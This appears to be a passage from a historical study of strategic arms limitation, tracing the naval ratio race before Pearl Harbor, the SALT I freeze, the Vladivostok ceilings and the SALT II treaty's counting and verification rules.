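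The two fleets started the race at a ratio that favoured Japan, and the Americans were slow to change it. In July 1940, Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70%, aiming to have a fleet for each ocean. Histories of the war commonly cite a Japanese naval forecast that Japan's strength would fall from about 70% of America's in late 1941 to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Writers often repeat these figures without citing a document, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. If they are right, Japan had reached the share that Kato Kanji had wanted since 1921, but could expect to lose it within a year or two.

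The expectation behind them is better documented. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper, which Costlow quotes, warned that American naval power would surpass Japan's "after next autumn" and that Japan would then have to surrender to the United States and Britain without a fight. A government that believes this has a reason to attack early. A and B would face the same problem if B, which has the larger factories, had just begun to use them.

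Maurer holds that the democracies hastened the war by rearming late. He argues that they should have taken the end of the treaties as a signal to rearm, and that trying to preserve the system in the changed conditions of the 1930s was "a serious strategic blunder". Their delay first gave Japan hope of rivalling them and then, in 1941, an incentive to strike before they caught up. Costlow agrees that arms control did not directly cause the war, but thinks it helped create the conditions for it. Hoffman disagrees, arguing that American rearmament began in 1934 in response to the conduct of Japan, Germany and Italy, and that by 1939 the United States had more ships under construction than Japan did.

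Maurer's argument explains why Japan attacked in December 1941 better than it explains why Japan wanted war. The American oil embargo that summer also gave Japan a deadline, since its fleet could not operate for long without imported fuel. Earlier rearmament might have deterred Japan, or it might have given it the same temporary opportunity to attack a few years sooner. By 1941, the admirals who had demanded an equal ceiling in 1934 were planning around a ratio of 30%, lower than any treaty had required.

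## SALT I, 1969–72: an unequal freeze on missiles

By 1967 the United States had stopped adding missile launchers, with 1,054 for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 656 on submarines. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen ICBMs during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but by 1969 it had roughly as many as the United States. It was still far behind in submarine missiles and heavy bombers, though it was building more missile submarines.

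The two governments began negotiating mostly because of missile defences. Both were developing anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which fire interceptors at incoming warheads. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary until 1968, feared that each side would answer the other's defences with more missiles. Suppose B thinks it needs to land 100 warheads on A to deter an attack. If A builds interceptors that can stop 50, B needs 150, and A then faces a force that has grown by half. According to the official American history, reposted in Russian Life's *SALT I Treaty* (2007), the negotiators wanted to end this competition before it drove offensive forces higher. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, ran from November 1969 to May 1972.

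### The terms of the freeze

On 26 May 1972, in Moscow, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Interim Agreement, which froze offensive missile launchers for five years. Under the freeze, neither side could start building fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 or convert launchers for light or older missiles to hold modern heavy ones. Submarine launchers could not exceed the number in service or under construction on the day of signature, unless the extra ones replaced old launchers.

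The agreement's text contains neither of the totals that historians usually give for the freeze, 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones. The copy in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) has no ICBM number. The ICBM figures come from a letter that the State Department (1972) sent to Nixon two weeks later, which counted 1,054 American launchers and estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,618 finished or under active construction. The Soviet government declared no ICBM total, so the freeze held it to a number that Washington had worked out from satellite photographs, although summaries such as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* give these figures as the limits themselves.

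Under a protocol that limited submarine launchers, the United States could go from 656 to 710 by scrapping 54 old ICBM launchers, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950 by scrapping 210 old launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet total as a share of the American |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 | 154% |
| Submarine launchers, May 1972 | 656 | 740 | 113% |
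| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 | 138% |
| ICBM launchers after every swap | 1,000 | 1,408 | 141% |
| Submarine launchers after every swap | 710 | 950 | 134% |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 | 138% |

The lower half assumes that the Soviet Union gave up old ICBMs in exchange for all its extra submarine launchers. The totals stay the same, but the forces become safer, because a submarine at sea is much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than a missile at a known location on land.

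The United States thus accepted 73% of the Soviet total, close to the share of the American fleet that Japanese admirals had wanted in 1921. The baseline also favored the side that was building. At the Washington conference the Americans had given unfinished battleships only partial credit, while the 1972 freeze counted an unfinished launcher as a whole one. The United States had no ICBM launchers under construction, so on land the rule helped only the Soviet Union. Either side could also have started new ICBM launchers in the five weeks between the signature and 1 July, so Vladimir Semenov and Gerard Smith, the chief Soviet and American negotiators, agreed that both sides would observe the terms from the day of signature.

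Launchers were convenient to count because satellites could photograph a silo (the underground shaft that holds an ICBM) or a submarine on the slipway, but not the warheads inside a missile. The agreement provided for no inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites and other sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other side's or hide launchers from them.

Limits on quality were much weaker. The parties agreed not to increase the dimensions of silos "significantly", which Smith and Semenov understood as an increase of more than 10–15%. If that applies to width and depth alike, the volume can grow by a third to a half (1.1³ is about 1.33, and 1.15³ about 1.52). The Americans also wanted a common definition of a heavy missile. When the Soviet delegation refused, Smith's team declared on its own that it would treat as heavy any ICBM significantly larger in volume than the largest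 existing light one. The declaration was not binding, and in the mid-1970s the Soviet Union put the much larger SS-19 into silos that had held light missiles.

### Why Washington accepted fewer launchers

The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, set out the administration's case. They were written to win over Congress but are fairly frank about the weak points. They predict that critics will call the result Soviet superiority, and advise speakers to compare it with what would happen without an agreement.

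The United States had no plans for more land-based launchers, and even with a crash programme it could not have had another missile submarine before 1978 or 1979. Soviet yards were producing eight or nine submarines a year. At that rate the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines in five years, carrying over 1,000 missiles. The protocol limited it to 62 submarines and 950 missiles. At the Washington naval conference, Hughes could offer to scrap a large unfinished fleet in exchange for limits on other navies. In 1972 the Americans had little comparable to offer, so they had to accept the numbers roughly as they stood. In a 1973 briefing published by the European history archive CVCE (2003), an American official, apparently Kissinger, acknowledged that both sides had frozen their forces at levels they could foresee anyway, but rejected the charge that his government had agreed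 to inferiority.

This defence depends entirely on a guess about what the Soviet Union would have built. Kissinger's staff conceded that it might not have intended to go beyond its existing number of ICBMs. In Senate testimony of July 1972, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the strategist William Van Cleave said that people who compared the agreement with hypothetical 1977 force levels were deliberately ignoring the levels at the beginning of SALT. The United States still had more missile launchers than the Soviet Union when the talks opened, so by his baseline it had negotiated for two and a half years and ended up behind. He was right that the United States had lost its lead, but the talks had not caused this. American launcher numbers had been flat since 1967, and Congress showed little interest in adding more.

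The other half of the case concerned what the freeze left out, above all MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send each of several warheads to a separate target. Some Soviet missiles already carried several warheads, but these all fell around the same target.

The United States was fitting 550 of its 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs with three warheads each. With one warhead on each of the other 450, the Minuteman force would carry 2,100, the figure in Kissinger's notes. The United States was also converting 31 of its 41 missile submarines to the Poseidon missile, which could carry ten warheads. Each submarine had 16 tubes, so the 496 Poseidons could carry up to 4,960. The 54 old Titan ICBMs and 160 unconverted submarine missiles, counted as one warhead each, bring the total to about 7,300. The Soviet Union would have 2,358 on the same basis, less than a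 third as many. Nothing in the Interim Agreement slowed the American conversions.

MIRVs also remove a protection that large forces have in Schelling's missile duel, where each attacking missile can hit only one target. Suppose A and B have 100 missiles each, and each warhead has an even chance of destroying its target. With single warheads, A must fire all 100 missiles to destroy 50 of B's, leaving it none against B's remaining 50. With three warheads on each missile, A can destroy about 50 by firing 34, leaving it 66 against 50. Both sides start with equal numbers of launchers in each case, but only in the second does the side that strikes first come out ahead.

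The two governments did not ban MIRVs because they disagreed about what to limit and how to verify it. According to the notes, the Americans proposed limits on testing and deployment, which they thought were the easiest to verify. The Soviet side proposed limits on production and deployment and would not accept on-site inspection. Each proposal suited the side that made it, because the Americans had been testing MIRVs since 1968. A test ban would have kept the Soviet Union from learning what the Americans already knew, while a ban on production and deployment that allowed tests would have let it catch up.

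The freeze also did not cover bombers. According to the notes, the United States had about 450 B-52s and the Soviet Union had about 190 heavy bombers. About 280 of the B-52s were to carry up to 20 short-range missiles each, to attack targets without flying over them.

### Equal limits on missile defences

The ABM Treaty, signed the same day, gave both countries identical limits. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and the other around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. Neither could build a nationwide defence or lay the groundwork for one. According to the State Department, the centres of the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that neither country could join them into a single larger defence.

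Equality was much easier to arrange for missile defenses because there was so little to scrap. The Soviet Union had a system around Moscow but had not started one to protect its silos. The United States was building one to protect silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but had not started one at Washington. The treaty permitted both kinds, so each country could keep the one it had and add the other. The only real sacrifice was an American site in Montana, where building had begun. Kissinger's staff wrote that Congress would never have paid for the full system in any case.

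The low ceiling on defences also made the inequality in missiles less dangerous. Even if they all worked, 200 interceptors could stop at most 200 warheads, and two Poseidon submarines could carry 320. The Soviet Union's 648 extra launchers mattered much less if the United States could be sure that a few surviving submarines would get their warheads through. For the same reason, Kissinger's notes treat limits on Soviet defences as at least as important as the survival of American missiles on the ground.

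The equal limits were not equally valuable to the two sides. The critics anticipated in the notes said that nobody wanted a defence of Washington, while the Moscow system could be of some use against the smaller Chinese, British and French forces. The United States never built a site at its capital. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area each, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002.

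The Interim Agreement was to last five years because its negotiators meant it as a stopgap. The official American account, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces, describes it as a holding action. Either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. On 9 May the American delegation had warned that if no fuller limits on offensive weapons followed within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty too.

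### "Equality and equal security"

Soviet negotiators did not accept that they were ahead. They asked for "equality and equal security", meaning that a fair agreement had to take into account every threat each country faced as well as the forces of the two signatories. The Nautilus Institute's *An Evaluation of Soviet Strategic Naval Objectives* notes that they kept raising the factors that favoured the United States.

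One of these was what Americans called forward-based systems, mainly aircraft in Europe and on carriers that could drop nuclear weapons on Soviet territory. The Soviet delegation considered a weapon strategic if it could strike the other party's homeland. It therefore wanted to count every American weapon that could reach the Soviet Union, but not its own medium-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe but not the United States. The Americans counted weapons of intercontinental range instead, and argued that the aircraft in Europe were there to defend allies. Neither definition covered the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe, which West Germans might well have found odd. The monograph *Equal Security* borrows the phrase for the claim of NATO's European members that an agreement between the superpowers should protect them as well.

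British and French missiles were another grievance. On 17 May Semenov said the Soviet Union would accept the United States and its NATO allies having up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. Subtracting the 41 American submarines and their 656 launchers leaves nine submarines with 144 launchers, which matches the British and French programmes. If the allies built more, he said, the Soviet Union could add a corresponding number. Smith replied a week later that the United States did not accept the validity of these considerations. Both men repeated their positions on the day of signature.

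The balance looks quite different depending on whose weapons go into the count:

| Weapons counted | American or Western side | Soviet side |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers under the freeze | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Those, plus heavy bombers | 2,160 | 2,548 |
| Those, plus British and French submarine missiles | 2,304 | 2,548 |
| American and Soviet missile warheads after the planned American conversions | about 7,300 | 2,358 |

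In the third row the Soviet lead is down to 244. The United States had more forward-based aircraft than that, so counting them would put it ahead. But if NATO could then add the hundreds of Soviet medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union would lead again.

Semenov also complained about submarine bases. American missile submarines used ports in Scotland, Spain and Guam, while Soviet ones had a long voyage to get within range of their targets. To use invented numbers, if a patrol lasts 60 days and the trip takes an American submarine three days each way and a Soviet one ten, the American submarine spends 54 days within range and the Soviet one 40. At that rate, 41 American submarines provide as much time within range as about 55 Soviet ones. Smith rejected this argument when the Soviets made it, but Kissinger made much the same point in his notes to reassure Congress that, thanks to forward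 bases, the smaller American fleet could still cover more targets.

The two governments could therefore sign the same figures for different reasons. Semenov saw the larger Soviet submarine fleet as partial compensation for allied submarines and foreign bases, while Kissinger's staff accepted it to stop Soviet submarine construction. The agreement was in effect a bargain over offsetting asymmetries, and it worked for five years although the two sides never agreed on how to value them.

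"Equal security" is flawed as a permanent rule. A Soviet Union as strong as the United States, Britain and France together would be stronger than the United States alone, and Washington could then complain that its own security was not equal. Britain had the same problem in the naval talks of the 1930s, when it wanted a fleet to match both Germany and Japan. Norman Davis, representing the United States, argued in 1936 that equal navies would not give equal security because countries were so differently placed. Soviet diplomats now made a similar argument against the United States.

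The Soviets kept pressing their claim over British and French forces after SALT I. In 1985, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*, Moscow offered to cut its SS-20 missiles to the combined British and French total. *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025) follows the dispute from SALT I to the present.

### Senator Jackson's amendment

The loudest critic in Washington was Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who favoured missile defences and distrusted better relations with Moscow. According to Michael Krepon's *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Jackson cared far more about the potential Soviet lead in land-based missiles than about American advantages in submarines and bombers. He could not hope to defeat the agreements, which only two senators opposed, so he attached an amendment to the resolution approving the freeze. It asked the president to seek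 a later treaty that, among other things, would not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to the ...".

The wording was hard to vote against. It was also hard to interpret, because Jackson explained it differently as the debate went on. On 3 August he asked for equality with the Soviet Union in land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal numbers of launchers, taking account of throw-weight, the payload a missile can lift. By 7 September he was counting ICBMs, submarine missiles and intercontinental bombers. The Soviet lead under the freeze was 648 if only missile launchers counted and 388 if bombers were included. Taking account of throw-weight would have made it larger, since Soviet missiles were generally bigger.

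The word "intercontinental" excluded American aircraft in Europe, and British and French weapons were not American forces. Under Jackson's rule, a future president therefore could not accept the lower American total that Semenov had asked for as compensation for either.

The administration had been telling Congress that American quality made up for Soviet numbers, but it supported the amendment anyway. A Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) called this an odd way to operate. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35. Krepon dates the vote to 11 September, but Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* dates it to 14 September. The resolution became law on 30 September as *Public Law 92-448* (U.S. Congress, 1972). In the same law Congress endorsed a passage from a declaration that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in Moscow, which based peaceful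 relations on "the principle of equality", though the two governments still disagreed about what to count.

### Quality against numbers

Jackson held that technology could not substitute for numbers. That is hard to defend for 1972, when a Poseidon missile with ten warheads could do things that a missile with one could not. Nixon took a broader view at a press conference, recorded in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *President Nixon's Arms Control Press Conference*. When a reporter asked why he wanted the new B-1 bomber although the Soviet Union showed little interest in bombers, he answered that each power needs forces suited to its own security, and that the United States was a land and sea power while the Soviet Union was primarily a land power.

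Jackson's better argument was that, over time, the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs but the United States could not catch up in launchers. The freeze fixed the number of launchers, in which the Soviet Union led, but did not limit warheads, in which the United States led. The briefing notes also listed this as an objection to expect. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* record that, early in the next round of talks, CIA director James Schlesinger told Nixon that SALT I had slowed the growth of Soviet forces but left the Soviet Union free to improve its weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973.

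Throw-weight mattered because it limited how many warheads a missile could carry. If the Soviet Union put ten warheads on each of about 300 heavy missiles, those missiles would carry 3,000 warheads, nearly three for every American ICBM launcher. If each warhead had an even chance of destroying its target, only about 150 of the 1,054 launchers would survive. The American submarines at sea would not be affected, so by the standard of sufficiency the United States could still retaliate. Jackson's supporters wanted more than the ability to retaliate. They did not want a president to face a crisis with most of his land-based missiles open to attack while the other side's were safe.

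Kissinger tried to write the trade of quality for numbers into a treaty. In July 1974 the two sides discussed extending the Interim Agreement for two or three years and offsetting its unequal totals with an American lead in missiles with MIRVs. In a press briefing afterwards, now in the Ford Library's collection, he said that the talks had made some progress but that it was very difficult to relate an advantage in total numbers to one in multiple warheads. This was difficult because the lead required depended on how many warheads each missile carried. If a missile with three warheads counts as three missiles, it adds two to the total, so the United States would need 324 more of them than the Soviet Union to cancel a deficit of 648 launchers. If each missile carried ten warheads, the United States would need 72 more.

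Any such bargain would also have expired just as new weapons arrived on both sides, including the American Trident submarine and the B-1. An offset calculated for the missiles of 1974 could have been badly wrong by 1979. Within months, the negotiators dropped the idea in favour of equal totals.

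## Vladivostok and SALT II, 1974–79: equal ceilings

On 7 October 1974 President Gerald Ford met his National Security Council to decide what the United States should ask for when the missile freeze ran out in 1977. The minutes, published by the Office of the Historian, show that his advisers agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what equality meant.

Henry Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, began with what each country would probably build anyway. He expected the United States to have about 2,000 delivery vehicles (missile launchers and heavy bombers) in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union about 2,500. An agreement could set the same total for both sides and let each design its own force. Or it could offset a lead for one side with a lead for the other. In his example, the Soviet Union would have 2,200 delivery vehicles to America's 2,000, and the United States would have 1,350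 missiles with MIRVs to the Soviet Union's 1,050.

James Schlesinger, now defence secretary, wanted equal totals. "The focal point for equality is equal aggregates," he told Ford. This was Schelling's argument and used his term, though Schlesinger may not have had him in mind. Schlesinger thought the public and Congress would not accept anything else, and he reminded Ford of the Jackson amendment. He also argued that the American lead in technology would not last. His deputy, William Clements, agreed, and so did General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted the equal totals to fall over time.

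Ford asked what good a right to 2,500 launchers would be if Congress would not pay for them. Schlesinger answered that the treaty would run for 11 years and bind governments nobody could yet foresee. He added that the United States could reach 2,600 for about $1 billion a year by keeping its old bombers and submarines alongside the new ones.

They then argued about what the trade was worth. Schlesinger and Brown both said that once a country had about 600 MIRVed missiles, another 300 added little. Kissinger replied that by the same reasoning 200 extra launchers could do little harm. Schlesinger said they would, because launchers also affected the number of targets an attacker had to hit and how people perceived the balance. Ford was unconvinced and said he would happily debate the point on the floor of Congress with 300 more MIRVed missiles on his side.

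Fred Iklé, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called his compromise "equal rights unequally exercised". In a variant that Kissinger explained, each side could choose either more missiles and fewer MIRVs or fewer missiles and more MIRVs. The rule would have been the same for both countries, but their forces could have differed. Kissinger suspected that Soviet leaders would need a simpler offer.

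Kissinger's own objection to simple equal totals was that they left everything else unrestricted. The Ford Library's *Secretary Kissinger's Talking Points* (1974), written for the next meeting, calls the idea simple and says it put a minimum of restraint on American forces. Kissinger told Ford that he would have a hard time defending a ceiling of 2,500 with no limit on MIRVs, even to himself.

### The bargain at Vladivostok

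Ford met Leonid Brezhnev near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November. The American opening position, set out in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the first day, combined the two approaches. The Soviet Union would be allowed 2,400 delivery vehicles and the United States 2,200 until the end of 1983, with an American lead in MIRVs. Both sides could then reach the same totals by 1985.

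Brezhnev preferred to write an equal ceiling of 2,400 into the agreement and have Ford promise in a letter that the United States would not build the last 200. In 1934 Japan had asked for an equal ceiling and unofficially promised not to build up to it. Brezhnev was now offering the United States an equal ceiling on the same condition. Kissinger refused because a letter that Congress might not know about would be dangerous at home and might not bind the next president.

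Brezhnev then asked about a permanent trade in which the Soviet Union would lead in launchers and the United States in MIRVs. Kissinger said he would personally prefer this on strategic grounds. He explained that with equal numbers, the last 200 American systems would be old ones of little use against the Soviet Union. Ford agreed on the substance but said he could not win support for an unequal agreement in the United States, and that his opponents could use it to bring in a government less committed to good relations.

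The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, answered that his government would face questions too, about American bases in Europe, British and French weapons, and American submarines in European ports. Ford offered to stop using the naval base at Rota, Spain, for nuclear submarines. Later that evening Brezhnev proposed 2,400 delivery vehicles and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side, and said both governments could easily explain these figures to their peoples.

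Ford and Kissinger therefore accepted equal numbers, although both thought an unequal trade made more military sense. With equal numbers, nobody had to defend an exchange rate between launchers and MIRVs.

On the second day Ford proposed a limit of 200 on Soviet heavy missiles with MIRVs, and offered in return to accept a ban on air-launched missiles with a range above 3,000 kilometres. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 24 November, Kissinger admitted that 200 or 300 would make no strategic difference, but said the limit would have symbolic value in the United States. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told his own side that it would not want more than 200 anyway. Gromyko and Brezhnev wanted to keep the right to deploy more, and neither proposal succeeded.

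Kissinger gave Dobrynin the written terms on 10 December. The Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire* sets these limits for October 1977 to the end of 1985:

- up to 2,400 delivery vehicles for each side, made up of ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers
- up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs within that total
- free choice of the mix, except that neither side could build new ICBM silos

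The paper does not mention American aircraft in Europe or the British and French forces. The Soviet Union had demanded compensation for them since 1969 and now dropped the demand, at least for this agreement. The paper also omits the promise about Rota. Kissinger had said that Ford would make this small concession on American bases in a separate letter when the two countries signed the treaty.

Ford told reporters that the ceilings were well below the forces otherwise expected, according to a transcript in the Ford Library. An editorial in Aviation Week (1974) claimed that the agreement let both countries do "pretty much what they already contemplated". Kissinger's October estimates support the editorial. The two countries planned about 4,500 delivery vehicles between them, and the agreement allowed 4,800. It would have cut the Soviet plan by about 100 and let the United States go 400 above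 its own. Ford's claim depends on what the Soviet Union would have done after 1977 without an agreement, when it could have dug new silos and kept its old missiles.

### Cruise missiles and the Backfire

Ford and Brezhnev had hoped to sign a treaty in 1975. It took until 1979, mainly because the two governments could not agree on which weapons counted toward the ceiling of 2,400. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two main obstacles were cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber that Americans called the Backfire.

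A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that flies to its target under power, while a ballistic missile is launched upwards by a rocket and then falls. On the morning of 24 November, Ford offered to count every ballistic missile on an aircraft if its range exceeded 700 kilometres. Brezhnev left out the word "ballistic" when he summed up the terms, and the text of 10 December refers only to "air-to-surface missiles" with a range above 600 kilometres. Nobody in the published record remarked on the omission. It mattered a great deal because neither country had ballistic missiles on its bombers, and the United States was about to have cruise missiles on its own.

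Taken literally, the December text counted a B-52 with 20 long-range cruise missiles as 20 delivery vehicles, so 120 such bombers would have used up the whole American ceiling. The United States interpreted the text as counting each bomber as one.

The Backfire, or Tu-22M, could easily bomb Western Europe and China. Americans argued about whether it could also reach the United States, for example by refuelling in the air. At a meeting in October 1974, Schlesinger included about 150 Backfires in his estimate of future Soviet strength, and Kissinger said the plane was closer to the FB-111, a medium American bomber, than to the B-1. Minutes of a later meeting, also published by the Office of the Historian, show that Kissinger was doubtful about proposing to count the Backfire after Gromyko had rejected a more generous offer.

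The Backfire raised the same difficulty as the American aircraft in Europe. Both were medium-range planes that might reach the other side's homeland under some conditions. Each government wanted to count the other's planes and leave out its own, and the treaty counted neither.

Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 and tried to improve on the Vladivostok terms. That March his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, offered Moscow either deeper cuts with tighter qualitative limits, or a treaty close to the Vladivostok terms that put off limits on the Backfire and cruise missiles. The Soviet government rejected both as inconsistent with what it had agreed with Ford. The eventual package consisted of a treaty lasting to the end of 1985, a protocol on disputed weapons, expiring at the end of 1981, and a statement of aims for the next talks.

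### The ceilings in the 1979 treaty

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* includes the numbers that each government declared that day. In 1972 the Soviet Union had declared no ICBM total.

| | Limit for each side | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
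|---|---|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The overall limit would fall to 2,250 during 1981, requiring the Soviet Union to scrap 254 delivery vehicles and the United States 33. The United States would probably have given up even less in practice, since it could have met the limit by scrapping bombers that no longer flew. The treaty counted weapons in storage as well as those in service, which would explain why the United States declared 573 heavy bombers when Kissinger had spoken of about 450 B-52s five years earlier.

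The ceilings were nested. A country that built all 820 of the MIRVed ICBMs it was allowed could also have 380 MIRVed missiles on submarines and 120 bombers with cruise missiles. It could have more of those bombers only by giving up a MIRVed missile for each extra one. Within the ceilings each side chose its own mix, and a bomber, a small missile and a very large one each counted as one unit. But neither side could build new fixed ICBM launchers, so both could move their forces from land to sea or air but not back. This suited people who worried about surprise attack, because silos were the easiest launchers to find and hit.

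The treaty settled the cruise missile dispute largely on American terms. Each bomber armed with long-range cruise missiles counted as one toward the 1,320 limit, however many it carried. In exchange, neither side could put more than 20 on a bomber of an existing type, or average more than 28 across all its bombers that carried them. The protocol banned the deployment of long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea until the end of 1981.

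The Backfire stayed outside the limits. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement describing it as a medium-range bomber and promising that the Soviet Union would not enable it to strike the United States, by refuelling or otherwise, and would not increase production. He confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that he considered these promises essential to the treaty. At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could still have added about 195 Backfires by the end of 1985, equal to almost 9% of its ceiling.

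### The heavy missiles

The limits on heavy missiles were worded the same for both countries but had quite different effects. The negotiators defined a heavy ICBM as one larger than the largest light ICBM, the Soviet SS-19. Neither side could build more fixed launchers, convert a light launcher to hold a modern heavy missile, or put heavy missiles on mobile launchers. The Soviet Union already had about 300 launchers for heavy missiles, for which it had developed the SS-18. The United States had none for modern heavy missiles, so it could not acquire any before the treaty expired.

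Kissinger had told Brezhnev at Vladivostok that the United States would not build heavy missiles, so the treaty's heavy-missile clause barred weapons it had not planned to build. But Schlesinger had defended equal totals in 1974 by arguing that a right was worth having even if the country never used it. By his standard, the heavy-missile clause was the most unequal in the treaty.

The treaty also clarified how much silos could grow. In 1972 the two sides had allowed an increase of 10–15% without making clear what that meant for volume. The new limit on growth was 32% of the original volume, which probably comes from a 15% increase in diameter alone, since 1.15² is about 1.32.

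### Counting missiles by type

Satellites still could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so Kissinger told Brezhnev at Vladivostok that the Americans would count any missile they detected with MIRVs as one MIRVed missile, whether it had three warheads or 23. Brezhnev agreed that nobody could count the warheads anyway.

SALT II counted missiles according to how they had been tested, which both countries could watch from a distance. Once either side had tested a missile with two or more independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some carried only one warhead. Every launcher of a type that had held or fired such a missile counted too. The Soviet Union had tested the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 with both single warheads and MIRVs, so it had to count them all as MIRVed. The rule could make a force look stronger than it was, but it made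 it hard to hide MIRVs among single-warhead missiles.

The treaty also capped the number of warheads. An existing type of ICBM could carry no more than the largest number tested on that type by 1 May 1979. Submarine missiles of every type shared a single limit of 14, the most that either side had tested on any of them. The table gives the largest number tested on each type:

| Missile | Based | Most warheads tested |
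|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | Land | 7, but the US promised to deploy no more than 3 |
| Poseidon (US) | Submarine | 14 |
| Trident C-4 (US) | Submarine | 7 |
| SS-17 (Soviet) | Land | 4 |
| SS-19 (Soviet) | Land | 6 |
| SS-18 (Soviet) | Land | 10 |
| SS-N-18 (Soviet) | Submarine | 7 |

A missile releases its warheads one at a time, manoeuvring between releases. A country might rehearse 12 releases while releasing only ten warheads, so the negotiators counted each release manoeuvre, even if the missile released nothing. They also banned ICBM warheads lighter than those already tested on the same type of missile, because lighter warheads would leave room for more.

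Verifying these rules depended on being able to monitor missile tests. Missiles send measurements to the ground during a test flight, and the treaty banned encrypting these measurements when that impeded verification. The treaty also banned the Soviet SS-16, a light ICBM. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the SS-16 seemed to share parts with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that the treaty did not limit, and that satellites would have had great difficulty telling the two apart.

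### What equal launchers leave unequal

Suppose A and B each have 1,000 missiles, with ten warheads on each of A's and three on each of B's. They have equal numbers of launchers, but A has 10,000 warheads and B has 3,000. If each warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo, three warheads aimed at each of 1,000 silos leave about 125 standing. A can do that with 300 missiles and keep 700, while B has to fire all 1,000.

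The treaty allowed the Soviet Union a large lead in warheads on land. If it had deployed all 820 of its MIRVed ICBMs, as 300 SS-18s with ten warheads each and 520 SS-19s with six each, they could have carried 6,120 warheads. The 550 American Minuteman IIIs could carry 1,650. The United States led at sea, where its Poseidons could carry 4,960 warheads at ten each. The 144 Soviet submarine launchers with MIRVs could carry 1,008 at seven each, the most the Soviet Union had tested, though the treaty left it plenty of room to add more.

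Throw-weight limited these numbers. In October 1974 Kissinger put it at about 7,000 pounds for the SS-17 and SS-19 and about 14,000 for the SS-18. The council had considered asking for a cap of 4 million pounds on the total throw-weight of missiles with MIRVs. Schlesinger had warned that at 7 or 8 million pounds, Soviet forces could be highly confident of destroying American ICBMs and still have enough left to attack American cities. On Kissinger's figures, the 820 missiles permitted by the 1979 ceilings could lift about 7.8 million pounds.

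Soviet negotiators had rejected such caps because the American lead was in other areas. When Kissinger proposed equal throw-weight for MIRVed ICBMs in March 1974, with no limit on MIRVs at sea, Brezhnev complained that the Americans wanted to limit only the technology the Soviet Union was good at. He had a point, because the Americans had chosen to build small missiles and put much of their force on submarines. General Brown told Ford that the United States had more MIRV capacity than it needed and was not even loading its Poseidons fully. When Ford said this sounded like the wrong policy, Brown replied that somebody had done the wrong thing many years ago.

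Equal ceilings on launchers also did not remove the threat to the Minuteman silos that had worried Jackson's supporters in 1972. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, says that a couple of hundred large, accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed the silos in a surprise attack, and the sub-ceiling of 820 allowed far more.

### "Essential equivalence"

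American officials used the term "essential equivalence" for a balance in which the totals matched but little else did. The two forces did not have to be equal in every category, but Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told Congress that Soviet advantages in some features had to be offset by American advantages in others. The American force should also be neither inferior nor seen as inferior, the balance should stay stable in a crisis, and Soviet leaders should not be able to use their missiles to extract political concessions.

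The idea is close to the offsetting trade that Ford gave up at Vladivostok, except that nobody had to negotiate how much each lead was worth. Each government could judge for itself whether the leads cancelled out. The idea was also hard to disprove, because how a force is "seen" depends on the observer. The Soviet generals used the phrase as well. Kissinger told the council in 1974 that he had heard them "yelling about essential equivalence", and General Brown said it was nice to agree with them on something.

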